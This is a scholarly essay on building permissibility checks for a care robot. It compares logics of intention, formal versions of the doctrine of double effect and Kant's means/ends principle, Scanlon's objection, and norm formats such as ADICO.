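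The belief clause is meant to exclude accidents. In a case from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, a man drives to his uncle's house to kill him, becomes so agitated that he loses control of the car, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. He wanted his uncle dead and caused the death, but he didn't carry out his intention. Cohen and Levesque's definition of intending an outcome has a similar clause, which correctly excludes this case because the man had no idea that losing control of the car would kill his uncle.

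Side effects are harder to handle. In this logic a possible world is a single timeline, and an agent can choose only timelines it believes possible, so whatever it believes inevitable is true in every timeline it chooses. The patient believes that every filling hurts, so in this limited sense she chooses the pain. Cohen and Levesque can still deny that she intends it if the choice does not persist. Suppose she later hears of a new anaesthetic and stops believing that fillings hurt. She then drops the pain from her choices without believing that it has happened or never will, so it was never a persistent goal.

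But if she never stops believing it and goes through with the filling, she chooses the pain before she has it and keeps choosing it until it comes. Rao and Georgeff make this objection, and Creel and colleagues, who otherwise defend the theory, concede that it avoids side effects "for the wrong reasons". The objection is serious for a permissibility check because a robot that always believed its plan would hurt someone would count as intending the injury, while a robot with the same aim that later stopped believing this would not.

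Creel and colleagues also respond to three criticisms by Singh. First, the original theory has a theorem that an agent's persistent goal comes true if the agent is never wrong in believing the goal has been achieved and does not give it up as impossible. The theorem does not require the agent to act, so a robot could achieve something wildly improbable by sitting still. Second, an agent cannot intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. A robot that has just knocked believes that it has, so it cannot have the persistent goal of having just knocked. Third, an agent with two intentions has to know in advance how it will interleave all their steps.

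Creel and colleagues address the standing-still problem by assuming that agents do not put off their commitments forever. For repeated actions, they tie each one to an expected outcome. A lumberjack's second chop is meant to make a deeper cut than his first, and the robot's second knock could be meant to reach someone who missed the first. For interleaving, they distinguish a weak intention, which is a commitment to bring something about, from a strong one, which adds the belief that one is now carrying out a plan that will succeed. An agent can hold several weak intentions while their plans are still incomplete. The drawback is that the nephew's accident fulfils his weak intention, although not a strong one. This matters little for a check that runs before he sets off, but it matters a good deal when assigning blame afterwards.

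The repair for repeated actions, which is to record the purpose along with the action, is worth copying in the intention record. The check can distinguish a second attempt to wake the occupant from a malfunction if the record contains "knock so that she answers", but not if it contains only "knock".

### Trees with branches removed

Rao and Georgeff treat intention as a basic attitude alongside belief and goal, and they change each world into a tree. The branches leaving a moment are the agent's options at that moment. An agent that is unsure of the facts has several trees, one for each way things might be. If a decision tree were converted into this form, the branches at a chance node would become separate worlds, and the branches at a decision node would stay inside one world.

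A sub-world is a tree with some of its branches removed. Each world that the agent believes possible must have a sub-world that is a goal world, containing the futures the agent wants. Each goal world must in turn have a sub-world that is an intention world, containing the futures the agent has committed to. This guarantees that the agent believes it has some way of achieving its goals. But the condition does not require every goal world to be a sub-world of a world the agent believes possible, so the agent may also have goal worlds that are not.

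Because of the extra goal worlds, the patient can intend the filling without intending the pain. In every tree she believes possible, each branch with a filling also has pain. One of her goal worlds comes from such a tree and contains both. Another contains the filling without the pain and corresponds to nothing she believes possible. An agent has something as a goal only if it is true in all the agent's goal worlds. The filling is true in both worlds and the pain in only one, so she has the filling as a goal but not the pain. The same construction works for her intentions, and it works however firmly she believes that fillings hurt. Cohen and Levesque cannot use it because they require every chosen world to be one that the agent believes possible.

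It is a little odd that the patient avoids intending the pain by having a goal world she thinks cannot come about. A more practical limitation is that the proofs show only that an agent *can* believe its action will have an effect without intending that effect, not which effects a particular agent intends. If a designer gives the robot only goal worlds in which the occupant gets hurt, the robot has the goal of hurting her, but it loses that goal if he adds one in which she isn't hurt. The logic preserves the distinction between intended and expected effects once someone has drawn it, but Bratman's marks are more useful for checking whether it was drawn correctly.

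Rao and Georgeff acknowledge other drawbacks. An agent that intends the filling and also *intends* that the filling bring pain has to intend the pain. It also intends every logical truth, such as that the tooth will either be filled or not, and believes every logical truth, which no real agent does.

In Rao and Georgeff's theory of commitment, none of the three kinds of agent drops an intention because it has become forbidden. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also gives up when it believes success is no longer possible, and an open-minded agent gives up when the intention no longer matches its goals. A robot that had already committed to "go in" could therefore carry on after the remark about the dictionary, so the permissibility check has to run again whenever a relevant belief changes. The check also has to cover more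 than the intention record, because their axioms make an agent attempt any single action it intends but don't stop it from doing things it doesn't intend.

### Moving a finger, pulling a trigger

An agent always intends an action under some description. Donald Davidson pointed out that the same movement can be described as moving a finger, pulling a trigger and committing murder. All three descriptions are true, but only the last one mentions what a rule against murder forbids. "Destroying a collection of cells" is also a true description of a murder, but it applies equally to washing one's hands with disinfectant. If an agent submits its plan as "destroy this collection of cells", a check that compares those words with the agent's rules will find no violation.

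By Rao and Georgeff's result, this murderer can intend to destroy the cells and believe that doing so will always bring about a person's death, yet not intend the death, just as the dentist's patient need not intend the pain. Something has gone wrong, since the death is much closer to what the murderer is doing than the pain is to having a tooth filled. But the formal relation is the same, because in both cases the agent intends one thing and believes that another inevitably follows.

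Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, adopts the opposite rule in a logic for testing an agent's principles of action. If one fact implies another, an agent that wills the first also wills the second. Under this rule the murderer wills the death, because destroying the cells implies it. The patient also wills the pain, if the logic contains the premise that a filling implies pain. Olson argues that an agent committed to a state of affairs is also committed to whatever the agent knows it entails. This is plausible for the murderer but much less so for the patient, who would gladly avoid the pain.

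A permissibility check is safer if it doesn't depend entirely on what the agent intends. A rule against *causing* death applies to the murderer under either logic, as long as the check has access to the predicted death. Rules about intention should rely on more than the agent's choice of words. By Bratman's third mark, the murderer intended the death if he would try again after the person somehow survived the destruction of the cells.

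### Three levels of action

Architectures that check actions under a description must translate motor commands into the terms used in rules. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) propose a three-level way to do this in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*. Their running example is a hypothetical therapy assistant built on a language model.

- A **primitive action** $a$ is something the agent executes directly, such as dialling a number.
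- A **macro action** $s_0a_1s_1a_2\ldots$ is a sequence that alternates between states of the world and primitive actions. It is one particular course of action together with its effects.
- A **macro action type** $\varphi$ is a predicate over macro actions, written as a formula in a logic that can express time. "Report the risk of self-harm" is an example. It is true of some courses of action and false of others, and so it picks out a set of them.

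Rules apply to the types. An agent has a reason to produce one string of text instead of another only because of what doing so amounts to, such as respecting someone's privacy. Since a macro action includes states as well as actions, this scheme amounts to judging a plan together with its effects, and it can express rules about sequences, such as the rule against leaving a resident alone outdoors.

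The agent executes primitive actions one at a time, but a type is true or false of a complete course of action, which doesn't yet exist when the agent dials. Jahn and colleagues write $a \models_s \varphi$ when doing $a$ in state $s$ accords with type $\varphi$, and they note that deciding this is not trivial when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose someone answers with probability 0.9 and, having answered, understands the message with probability 0.8. The call then has a 0.72 chance of becoming a report of the risk. If every possible continuation had to be a report, no call would count as reporting. If one were enough, dialling a wrong number might count, because the stranger who answers could pass the message on.

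Prohibitions have the same problem in reverse. Nearly every movement a robot makes might injure someone, but hardly any is certain to, so a limit on the probability of injury seems unavoidable. If the limit applies to each step separately, a sequence of permitted steps can still exceed it. For example, if opening a door has an independent 2% chance of hurting someone, each opening is within a 5% limit, but after fifty openings the chance that the robot has hurt somebody is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%. The limit therefore has to apply to the whole plan, or to a period such as a month.

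How a step should be described also depends on what the agent does next. Dialling an emergency number and then hanging up, for example, is not reporting an emergency. The intention record helps because it includes the planned next steps, but the plan may still fail. Rao and Georgeff point out that the world ends up in a different state depending on whether a thief robs a bank, tries and fails, or never tries. A check before the action can stop or allow only the attempt, so a designer has to decide whether each rule covers attempts, successes or both.

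Jahn and colleagues allow the decision-making part of their system to estimate the probability that an action falls under a permitted type. Their Guard tests the action separately and can block it, but they expect this test to be "probabilistic at best" in some settings. They describe two proof-of-concept implementations and leave the main evaluation and the modelling of types in a temporal logic to future work. The three levels make the problem precise, but Jahn and colleagues have not yet shown how often a working system would classify actions correctly.

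### A fixed vocabulary or every known description

One remedy for the description problem is to have the designer choose the descriptions instead of the agent. The designer lists those that matter morally, such as "kills someone", "injures a resident" and "enters without consent", and the check tests each plan and its predicted effects against the whole list. The check therefore tests whether the murderer's plan leads to a death, however he describes it.

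This fails when the list is incomplete. The therapy assistant, for example, starts with two rules, to protect private data and to follow the patient's explicit wishes. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is private, so the system derives the type "protect the location". Doing nothing falls under that type, so it passes the check. Doing nothing also means leaving a foreseeable risk of self-harm unreported, but the vocabulary has no term for that. Jahn and colleagues criticise fixed rule sets for having to capture the full moral complexity of a setting in advance, and they let an overseer add the missing rule after observing the case. The added rule improves the list, but the patient whose case revealed the gap was in danger in the meantime.

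A list can also be too coarse. Olson notes that a rule against harm with no exceptions would forbid a surgeon from cutting into a willing patient. The designer can add a term for consent, but other exceptions will follow, and the check must be able to apply every new term to real situations.

The other remedy is to check every description that follows from the agent's beliefs and stop the action if any is forbidden. This soon becomes unmanageable, because thirty independent facts about a situation can be combined into over a billion descriptions. Worse, nearly every good action has a bad-sounding description. Surgery can be described as cutting someone open, and the robot's rescue as entering a bedroom without consent. Allowing the action if at least one description is permitted would be no better, because a murder can also be described as moving a finger.

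The check could use the fullest description available, so that the occupant's danger counts along with her lack of consent. But most of that description is irrelevant, such as the day of the week and the colour of the door, so the check needs a way to pick out what matters. Olson's logic does a small part of this mechanically by replacing names with variables, so that a false promise to Jan becomes a false promise to someone. This replacement doesn't turn "destroying cells" into "killing". If the check instead keeps only the facts that its rules mention, it again depends on a fixed vocabulary.

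The word "known" also causes a problem, because an agent can have all the relevant facts and fail to combine them. The robot may believe that the biscuits contain nuts and that the occupant is allergic to nuts, without concluding that it is about to give her something dangerous. Rao and Georgeff's ideal agent would draw that conclusion automatically, but a real agent needs time to reach it and may use that time for something else.

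The fixed vocabulary seems the better starting point, provided that people can extend it and that the check applies it to predicted effects instead of the planner's wording. People can at least find and fill the gaps in an incomplete list. But some terms can't be applied from predicted effects alone. A surgeon and a torturer might make the same cut and expect the same wound, so the check must also consider the purpose of the cut to tell them apart.

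## Goal and justification: what the action is for

A surgeon asked to justify a cut can give three kinds of answer. She can state its purpose, which is to remove a tumour. She can cite the facts that favour it, such as that the tumour will kill the patient and that he has agreed to the operation. Or she can explain why she made the cut, months later at an inquiry. People call all three "the justification", so a designer has to decide which the agent should record.

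The reason that justifies an action, the agent's purpose and the explanation she gives can all differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. That the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason for it, a fact that counts in its favour. But a corrupt minister might introduce the same tax to benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. Her purpose would be bad, though the tax would have just as much in its favour, and she would presumably cite child obesity when explaining it to parliament.

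Explanations also have to allow for false beliefs. Othello kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful. She hasn't, but his belief still explains the killing. The robot that mistook a radio for the occupant also acted on a false belief, so an engineer investigating the action needs to find in the log what the robot believed at the time.

The encyclopedia uses "reason" to mean a consideration in the light of which someone acts, so it doesn't count a goal as one of the agent's reasons. If the goal is to get her off the floor, the reason is that she is lying there and can't get up. A goal justification therefore needs two entries, one for the purpose and one for the reasons for pursuing it.

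A program can also explain why a plan failed a moral test. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) describes a way to find the cause, for example that lying is bad and the plan includes a lie. This doesn't explain why the agent wanted to carry out the plan, and if someone asks the agent, its answer may not be the real reason.

### Reading up the tree

A goal-plan tree is a good way to record the purpose of an action. Reading down the care robot's tree shows how the robot intends to reach a goal, and reading up shows why it takes a given step. If the robot is calling a nurse, the goal above the call is that a nurse knows what happened, and the goal above that is the occupant's safety.

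The tree contains nothing that justifies its top goal. A programmer could replace "the occupant is safe" with "the maker has tonight's sleep data", keep "go in" as the plan and "enter the room" as its first step, and the tree would still be well formed. It would correctly record that the robot enters to collect data, but not whether anyone should want the data or whether the robot may collect it this way. That information has to come from elsewhere, such as a list of approved goals or a value attached to each goal.

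One action can also serve two goals. In the encyclopedia's example, someone hoovers early in the morning because she won't have time later and because it will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. She might also have both reasons but act on only one. The robot may likewise have both the safety goal and the data goal when it hears the thud. If the planner adopts "go in" for one of them, the tree shows which. If it chooses "go in" because the plan scores well on both goals, the record should list both, and an engineer can test how much each matters by removing it and checking whether the robot still goes in.

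### The case for using the purpose

Suppose the robot believes the occupant is in danger and enters either to help her or to collect sleep data for its maker. As with the laundry trip, the literal bedroom rule permits entry in both cases, but most people would object to the robot entering to collect data, for more than one reason.

The robot's next action depends on its purpose. A robot that has come to help will lift the occupant and leave when she is comfortable, while one that has come for data may stay all night. The occupant also accepted the robot on the understanding that it would look after her. Ordinary moral judgement seems to take purposes into account too. In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) cite experiments by Hauser and colleagues in which people's choices in moral dilemmas followed a principle about intentions, whatever their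 background. They add that criminal law usually requires a malicious intention.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord compare two self-driving cars, each of which must hit either a human or a dog. Both hit the dog, one to spare the human and the other because it has learned to like killing dogs and does so whenever it can. The cars have the same options and utilities, so an observer who knew only those would have to judge them alike. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord conclude that a moral check needs access to the agent's intentions.

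### Double effect, condition by condition

Hauser's subjects seemed to follow the doctrine of double effect, which allows some harms as side effects that it would forbid as means. The doctrine is usually credited to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that killing an attacker can be lawful if the defender intends only to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* takes four conditions from the *New Catholic Encyclopedia*. Here they are applied to the robot at the door, which believes that the occupant has fallen against the door and that pushing it open will bruise her.

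1. The act itself must be good or at least indifferent. Pushing a door open is indifferent.
2. The agent may permit the bad effect but may not will it, and should avoid it if the good effect is available without it. The robot must not aim at the bruise, and if the room has a second door it should use that one.
3. The good effect must come from the act and not from the bad effect. The robot reaches her because the door opens, and the bruise contributes nothing.
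4. The good effect must be good enough to compensate. Help after a fall is worth a bruise but not a broken neck.

A version by Joseph Mangan (1949) also requires the agent to intend the good effect. The robot that wants sleep data fails this condition because it doesn't intend her rescue, even though it doesn't will the bruise. The encyclopedia also suggests that the agent must try to minimize the harm, and Michael Walzer argues that the agent must accept some extra risk or burden to do so. For example, the robot might have to push slowly even though it is in a hurry.

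The lack of a bad intention isn't enough to justify an action. A doctor who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine can't defend himself by saying that he only foresaw the death. According to the encyclopedia, using harm as a means is also not always wrong, since surgeons amputate limbs to save lives and a dentist may probe a tooth to find out where it hurts. These permitted harms are hard to reconcile with the third condition as written, and the same problem arises when someone programs the condition.

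The doctrine also needs a way to decide which effects an agent intends. This is hard, as shown by the murderer who says he intended only to destroy some cells. Philosophers don't agree on how to tell when a harm is close enough to the means to count as part of them. Warren Quinn suggests asking instead whether the agent deliberately involved the victim in something to further its purpose by way of that involvement, and whether harm came of it. The murderer did this, however he describes the result. On Quinn's view, such harm needs a larger benefit to justify it but isn't always forbidden. An objection in the encyclopedia is that a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to shield others also satisfies Quinn's definition, so the definition can't explain why his act is permissible.

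Experiments by Joshua Knobe found that people are more willing to call a result intentional if they disapprove of it. For example, they may say that a man who diverts a runaway trolley from a rare wildflower onto a workman intended the workman's death, but deny this of a man who diverts it from five people onto one. In that case the moral verdict has influenced the judgment of intention that was supposed to support it. A designer who labeled each effect "intended" or "foreseen" by hand could have the same bias, which is a good reason to compute the labels from the plan.

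### Double effect in logic

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord write the doctrine in a logic that has operators for what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do. An action passes if it meets four conditions. No prohibition on it follows from the agent's background knowledge. The agent intends at least one good effect and no bad one. No bad effect is a means to a good one. And the benefit is large enough:

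$$\sum_{y=t+1}^{H}\Big(\sum_{f\in\alpha_I}\mu(f,y)-\sum_{f\in\alpha_T}\mu(f,y)\Big)>\gamma$$

Here $\alpha_I$ contains the facts that the action starts, and $\alpha_T$ contains the facts that it ends. The utility of fact $f$ at time $y$ is $\mu(f,y)$, $H$ is how far ahead the check extends, and $\gamma$ is a positive threshold. A fifth condition, that the agent would rather not be in the situation at all, requires difficult counterfactual reasoning and is left for later work.

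The program tests whether a bad effect is a means by removing everything from the background knowledge that mentions the people and objects in that effect. If the good effect no longer follows, the bad effect was a means to it. In both simulated trolley cases, two people are on the main track. In the first, the agent can divert the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill a third person. The two would survive even if he were not there, so his death is a side effect and the action passes. In the second, the agent can push him in front of the trolley to stop it. Nothing would stop the trolley without him, so his death is a means and the action fails. The two cases differ only on this condition. Each part of the computation took about a second or less.

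The test works here because the person who dies is not one of those saved. But when the robot bruises the occupant to rescue her, removing everything that mentions her also removes the rescue, so the bruise counts as a means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that their definition gives unintuitive results when the good and bad effects involve the same object. Their formalization also cannot handle uncertainty.

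The permissibility check also needs a source for the agent's intentions. In the simulations, a formula states that the agent ought to save the two people, and it follows in the logic that an agent that knows its situation and believes it has this obligation intends to save them. Utilities wouldn't be enough to identify intentions. Winning a million dollars has a high utility for most people, but few intend to win it, because they don't expect to succeed. A planning program is easier to check, because someone has given it an explicit goal.

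### Double effect for whole plans

Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, also take the purpose from the planner's goal. Their model has variables that describe the world, actions with preconditions and effects, an initial state, a goal, and outside events at set times. They assign a utility to each action and fact, and call anything with a negative utility bad. They define six principles for judging a whole plan.

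| Principle | A plan is permissible if | Uses the goal? | Difficulty of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | none of its actions is bad in itself | no | polynomial time |
| Utilitarian | no reachable state has a higher utility than its final state | no | PSPACE-complete |
| Do no harm | skipping some of its actions would not avoid any bad fact in its final state | no | co-NP-complete |
| Asimovian | no other plan would avoid any bad fact in its final state | no | PSPACE-complete |
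| Do no instrumental harm | no bad fact in its final state is a means to a goal | yes | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | it meets the five conditions below | yes | co-NP-complete |

The double-effect principle requires that (1) no action in the plan is bad in itself, (2) at least one goal fact is good, (3) no goal fact is bad, (4) no bad fact in the final state is a means to a goal, and (5) the utilities of the facts in the final state add up to more than zero.

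A fact is a means to a goal if deleting it from the effects of some set of the plan's actions would leave the goal unachieved. If a deletion makes a later step impossible, the program skips that step and carries on. It has to try deleting the fact from several actions at once, because a single deletion may not show that the goal depends on it. If a plan switches on a lamp and lights a candle so that someone can see an object, the object stays visible unless the light is deleted from both actions. Deleting every occurrence can also fail to show the dependence. If a plan presses a toggle switch twice, the light ends in the same state when both presses are removed, but not when only one is.

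This is why the fourth condition takes a lot of computation to check. A plan in which bad effects occur 20 times has over a million possible sets of deletions. A single set can show that a bad fact is a means. Verifying such a set is quick, but no known method is guaranteed to always find one quickly. The PSPACE-complete principles are thought to be harder, because the program has to search for other plans that the agent could have chosen. For the deontological principle, the program only has to check each action once.

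### One plan with two purposes

This example applies the test to the care robot's plan, using invented utilities. The occupant is lying against the closed door. The action "push" opens the door and bruises her. "Lift" is possible only when the door is open, and puts her into bed. Once she is lying there, a sensor in the bed sends a record of her sleep to the robot's maker, which she has not agreed to. Being in bed has utility 10, the bruise −1, the sent record −1, and everything else 0.

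The plan is to push and then lift. In the final state she is in bed with a bruise, and the maker has the record, so the total is $10-1-1=8$.

If the goal is for her to be in bed, the plan passes. Neither action is bad in itself. The only goal fact is good, with a utility of 10. If the program deletes the bruise from the effects of "push", the door still opens and she still ends up in bed, so the bruise isn't a means. The sent record isn't a means either, since she is already in bed when the sensor sends it. The total utility is above zero.

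If the goal is for the maker to have the record, the robot needs the same plan, because the sensor works only when she is in bed. But the only goal fact now has utility −1, and the plan fails the second and third conditions. The verdicts differ only because of the purpose, since both robots have the same beliefs, make the same movements and reach the same final state.

It does so only because the designer gave the record a negative value. A designer who thinks the data will improve care for other people might give it +1, and the data-collecting plan would then pass all five conditions. The test uses the top goal but relies on the designer's judgement of whether that goal is good.

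The fourth condition also gives a strange result if the door is jammed and opens only because the bruise makes the occupant flinch out of the way. When the program deletes the bruise, the door stays shut, the robot skips "lift", and she stays on the floor. The bruise therefore counts as a means, and the test forbids a rescue that she would surely want. The dentist's probing would fail the test for the same reason.

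### Treating persons as ends

Kant's principle that nobody may treat a person merely as a means handles the jammed door better. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Bentzen and Lindner, 2017) models a situation with actions, background conditions, consequences, and equations that determine which consequences follow. The model also lists the goals of each action, the persons involved, and whom each action or consequence helps or harms.

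One thing causes another, in this model, if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first. An action treats a person as a *means* if it causes something that affects her and that in turn causes one of its goals. It treats her as an *end* if at least one of its goals affects her positively and none affects her negatively. The action is permissible if, for every person $p$,

$$\text{Means}(p)\rightarrow\text{End}(p)$$

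At the jammed door, the bruise affects the occupant and causes the goal to be achieved, so the robot treats her as a means. But the goal is for her to be in bed, which benefits her, so the robot also treats her as an end and may go ahead. Bentzen and Lindner's own example is a man who has his leg amputated to survive.

The data-collecting robot fails the Kantian test, even if the data is valuable. Being in bed affects the occupant and causes the record to reach the maker, so the robot treats her as a means. The goal benefits the maker and perhaps its future customers, but not her. The benefit she gets from being in bed doesn't change this. Bentzen and Lindner give the example of Bob, who gives Alice flowers only because Celia will be happy to see Alice so pleased. Everyone gains, so double effect and utilitarianism permit his action, but the Kantian test doesn't unless Bob also makes Alice's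 happiness one of his goals.

This test is demanding, since a passenger has to include the taxi driver's earnings among her goals. But a programmer could satisfy it just by adding "the occupant is comfortable" to the data-collecting robot's listed goals. The test is therefore useful only if it uses the goals that drive the planner. Someone could check this by switching off the bed sensor. If the robot then leaves the occupant on the floor, her comfort wasn't one of its goals.

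Bentzen and Lindner also give a broader reading, in which an action treats someone as a means if any of its direct consequences affects that person. Diverting the trolley is permissible on the narrower reading but not on this one, because the death of the person on the side track is a direct consequence and the goal doesn't benefit him. On both readings, a bystander may let Alice drown, because he isn't using her as a means. Bentzen and Lindner therefore add a principle that the agent should choose, from the permissible actions, one whose goals benefit the most people. Without it, the robot could leave the occupant on the floor all night and still pass the permissibility check.

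Bentzen and Lindner put their test into a software library, and the other two papers also give precise definitions. But all three demonstrate their tests on textbook dilemmas with hand-written models. This shows that a program can use a purpose once someone has supplied it along with the values and causal links, which is much less than showing that a robot can apply the test correctly in a care home.

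### Thomson and Scanlon's objection

The double-effect test forbids the data-collecting robot to rescue the occupant, so if it is the only robot in the corridor, she stays on the floor. In his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, T. M. Scanlon discusses a similar objection to the doctrine by the philosopher Judith Thomson. A dying patient in great pain wants a drug that will relieve the pain but also kill him. His doctor dislikes him and would enjoy giving it. Her attitude is a serious fault, but it seems absurd to make him wait for a kinder doctor. Thomson thinks that people confuse whether an act is permissible with whether the person who does it is bad.

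Scanlon builds this into a more general argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. Moral principles are in the first place for people who are deciding what to do. They identify the considerations that count for and against an act, and the exceptions.
2. An act is impermissible if such considerations count decisively against it, and otherwise it is permissible.
3. The agent's purpose is not normally one of these considerations. If someone asks why he shouldn't break a promise for profit, the answer is that he promised. It would be odd to answer that he would be aiming at a profit.
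4. In the cases that seem to depend on purpose, the real difference is whether a benefit can justify an exception to a rule.
5. The purpose seems to matter because people also criticize agents afterwards for how they decided, and the purpose does matter there.

The argument depends mainly on the fourth premise. Suppose a hospital has enough of a drug to save either one patient or five others with the same disease. It may give the drug to the five. Now suppose the five need organs instead, and will get them if the one patient dies untreated. The hospital must not withhold the drug from him. Defenders of double effect say the difference is that the hospital would intend his death in the second case. Scanlon argues that other patients' need for the drug justifies an exception to the duty to treat him, but their need for his organs doesn't, because people have a special claim over their own bodies.

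Scanlon treats bombing in the same way. An attack on a munitions factory that will also kill civilians may be permissible if the factory is important enough and the attackers take care, but an attack on civilians to break public morale isn't, because civilians are not a military target. If a commander asks a prime minister to approve a factory raid that will probably also damage morale, she doesn't need to know which effect he secretly hopes for. Scanlon develops the argument further in *Moral Dimensions* (2008), whose first chapter is called "The illusory appeal of double effect".

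This gives a clear and rather attractive answer for the care robot. Either robot may go in and lift the occupant, because her danger justifies an exception to her privacy. Neither may leave the sensor on, since the maker's interest in her sleep doesn't justify one. The formal double-effect test, by contrast, allowed the helpful robot to send the data as a side effect. The older doctrine would have ruled this out because it requires avoiding the bad effect where possible, but the five formal conditions omit that requirement.

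On this view, the purpose is still worth knowing because it shows what kind of agent one is dealing with. Scanlon also accepts that it can matter because it helps predict what the agent will do. Someone who breaks a promise in order to hurt you, for example, may well do something worse next.

### Replies to the objection

Wołk points out that Scanlon attacks an absolutist version of double effect, on which permissibility depends solely on the agent's intention. The traditional doctrine has other conditions, which deal with the case of the lethal treatment for kidney stones. They don't help with Thomson's doctor, because everything in that case except the doctor's intention is as it should be. Under the doctrine, whether the doctor may give the drug therefore still depends on that intention.

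Another reply is that Thomson hasn't explained why the doctrine attracts people. According to Scanlon, Jonathan Bennett doubted that someone who harms as a means is a worse person than someone who accepts the same harm as a side effect. If Bennett is right, confusing judgments of acts with judgments of character wouldn't lead people to this distinction. *Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect* adds that even critics acknowledge the doctrine's intuitive appeal. But Scanlon offers an explanation of that appeal, and Knobe's results suggest that intuitions about intention already depend partly on moral judgments.

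People's intuitions don't always fit the doctrine either. In Thomson's Loop case, the side track curves back to the main one, so diverting the trolley saves the five only because it hits one person and stops. Many people think diverting it is still permissible, even though hitting him is a means to saving the five. Frances Kamm answers that someone can act *because* an effect will follow without intending that effect. Scanlon admits that the case is also a problem for the general rule he would like to replace double effect with.

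Consent provides a much better argument for considering purpose, and Scanlon supplies most of it. He imagines telling a close friend about his plans to run for office while she secretly intends to run for the same post. Scanlon says it would be wrong of her to let him go on because he would have stopped the conversation if he had known, so her intention matters only indirectly. But whether something matters directly or indirectly makes no difference to a permissibility check. If the occupant has agreed to let the robot in to look after her, entering to collect data falls outside the agreement, and the check can detect this only from the robot's purpose.

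This argument applies to entries that depend on consent. When the robot enters because she is in danger, it needs no consent, and Thomson's objection applies in full. A sensible rule might therefore consider the robot's purpose when entry depends on consent and ignore it when the robot enters because of danger.

The robot's purpose also helps in judging an unfinished plan, because the robot will fill in the missing steps with whatever serves its goal. For example, a robot whose goal is to collect data may turn round if it finds that the sensor is broken. Scanlon can accept that purpose helps predict what the robot will do, but a check that approves partial plans has to cover those predicted steps too.

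A check can also reject the data goal, give the robot the goal that the occupant is safe, and have it plan again, whereas Thomson's doctor can't start liking her patient on request. The new plan will contain the same push and the same lift, and the sensor can stay off. This answers the worry about waiting for a nicer doctor, if there is time to replan. The car that enjoys killing dogs has no time, and it will hit the human if a check stops it from swerving. In that case the check should allow the swerve, and engineers should take the car off the road afterwards.

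### What to store

A designer who accepts the doctrine of double effect needs to store the action's purpose, a value for each goal, the predicted effects, and enough of the causal structure to work out which effects are means. She should also store the alternatives the agent considered, because without them nobody can tell whether it could have done less harm.

A designer who agrees with Scanlon needs a record of the facts for and against the action, the exceptions to each rule, and what can justify those exceptions. The designer should also store the action's purpose, which is needed to check any rule or agreement that mentions purposes and to help engineers find a robot that does permissible things for alarming reasons. A designer who disagrees with Scanlon would differ mainly on whether a bad purpose is enough to stop an otherwise permissible action.

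Both robots should store the whole chain of goals up to the top one, because they have the same immediate purpose in lifting the occupant, which is to get her into bed. The sleep data appears only one level up.

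## Permissibility under listed rules

The most direct way to check permissibility is to compare the intended action with a list of norms. The usual format for norms does not include the agent's purpose.

### The parts of a norm

That format is ADICO, which Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues, in *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, adopt and credit to Crawford and Ostrom. The letters stand for attributes (whom the norm addresses), deontic (must, must not or may), aim (the action or state it regulates), condition (when it applies) and "or else" (what follows a breach). Their example is that a passenger must have a valid ticket when riding public transport, or else pay a fine. The bedroom rule also fits, with an invented "or else":

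| Part | In the bedroom rule | What the check compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | a care robot | beliefs about the agent |
| Deontic | must not | nothing (it settles what a match means) |
| Aim | enter the bedroom | the intended action |
| Condition | the occupant has not consented and is not in danger | beliefs about the situation |
| Or else | report the entry to a nurse | nothing, until there has been a breach |

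"Aim" is a confusing name because it refers to what the norm regulates, not what the agent is trying to achieve. None of the five parts refers to the agent's goal, so a designer who wants to allow rescues and forbid laundry trips has to fit the purpose into one of them. The condition is a poor place for it, since the check matches conditions against beliefs, and the robot could be wrong about its own purpose. It is better to widen the aim to "enter for any purpose except to help her" and have the check look up the purpose in the goal-plan tree.

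Permissibility is harder to check in a program when a rule prohibits a state rather than an action. To keep an agent from being on a train without a ticket, the program has to work out which actions lead to that state, and Winikoff and colleagues note that BDI platforms don't do this. Their workaround is to forbid the action that leads to the state, so an agent without a ticket must not board. But forbidding the action is not equivalent to forbidding the state. If the occupant invites the robot in and later tells it to leave, a robot that stays breaks a rule against being in her room without consent, but not a rule against entering without it.

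Winikoff and colleagues turn each norm into a small goal-plan tree with three plans, one that violates the norm, one that conforms to it, and one for agents the norm doesn't cover. The agent chooses between violating and conforming by comparing the consequences, so a passenger, for example, may decide to risk a fine. A strict permissibility check could use the same tree without the violating plan.

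### Obligations, prohibitions, permissions and deadlines

An obligation requires an action or state, a prohibition rules one out, and a permission allows one. Winikoff and colleagues leave permissions out because they don't constrain behaviour. In *Acting on Norm Constrained Plans*, Oren, Vasconcelos and colleagues treat them as exceptions that relax other norms. On their account, an agent violates an obligation or prohibition only if it fails to comply and no permission covers the failure. For example, an agent setting up a refugee camp must keep the X coordinate of the ground it clears below 30, but a permission extends the limit to 40. If the agent clears ground at 35, it does not violate the obligation. The permission would have no effect without the obligation.

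Obligations in this system also govern only *how* an agent does something. An agent that never clears any ground satisfies the obligation about coordinates. A care robot under such an obligation to lift residents gently could comply by leaving them on the floor, so its designer would also need a norm that requires it to lift them.

A deadline limits the time for complying. Shams and colleagues include one in every norm, which they write as

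$$n=\langle d\_o,\ a_{con},\ a_{sub},\ dl,\ c\rangle$$

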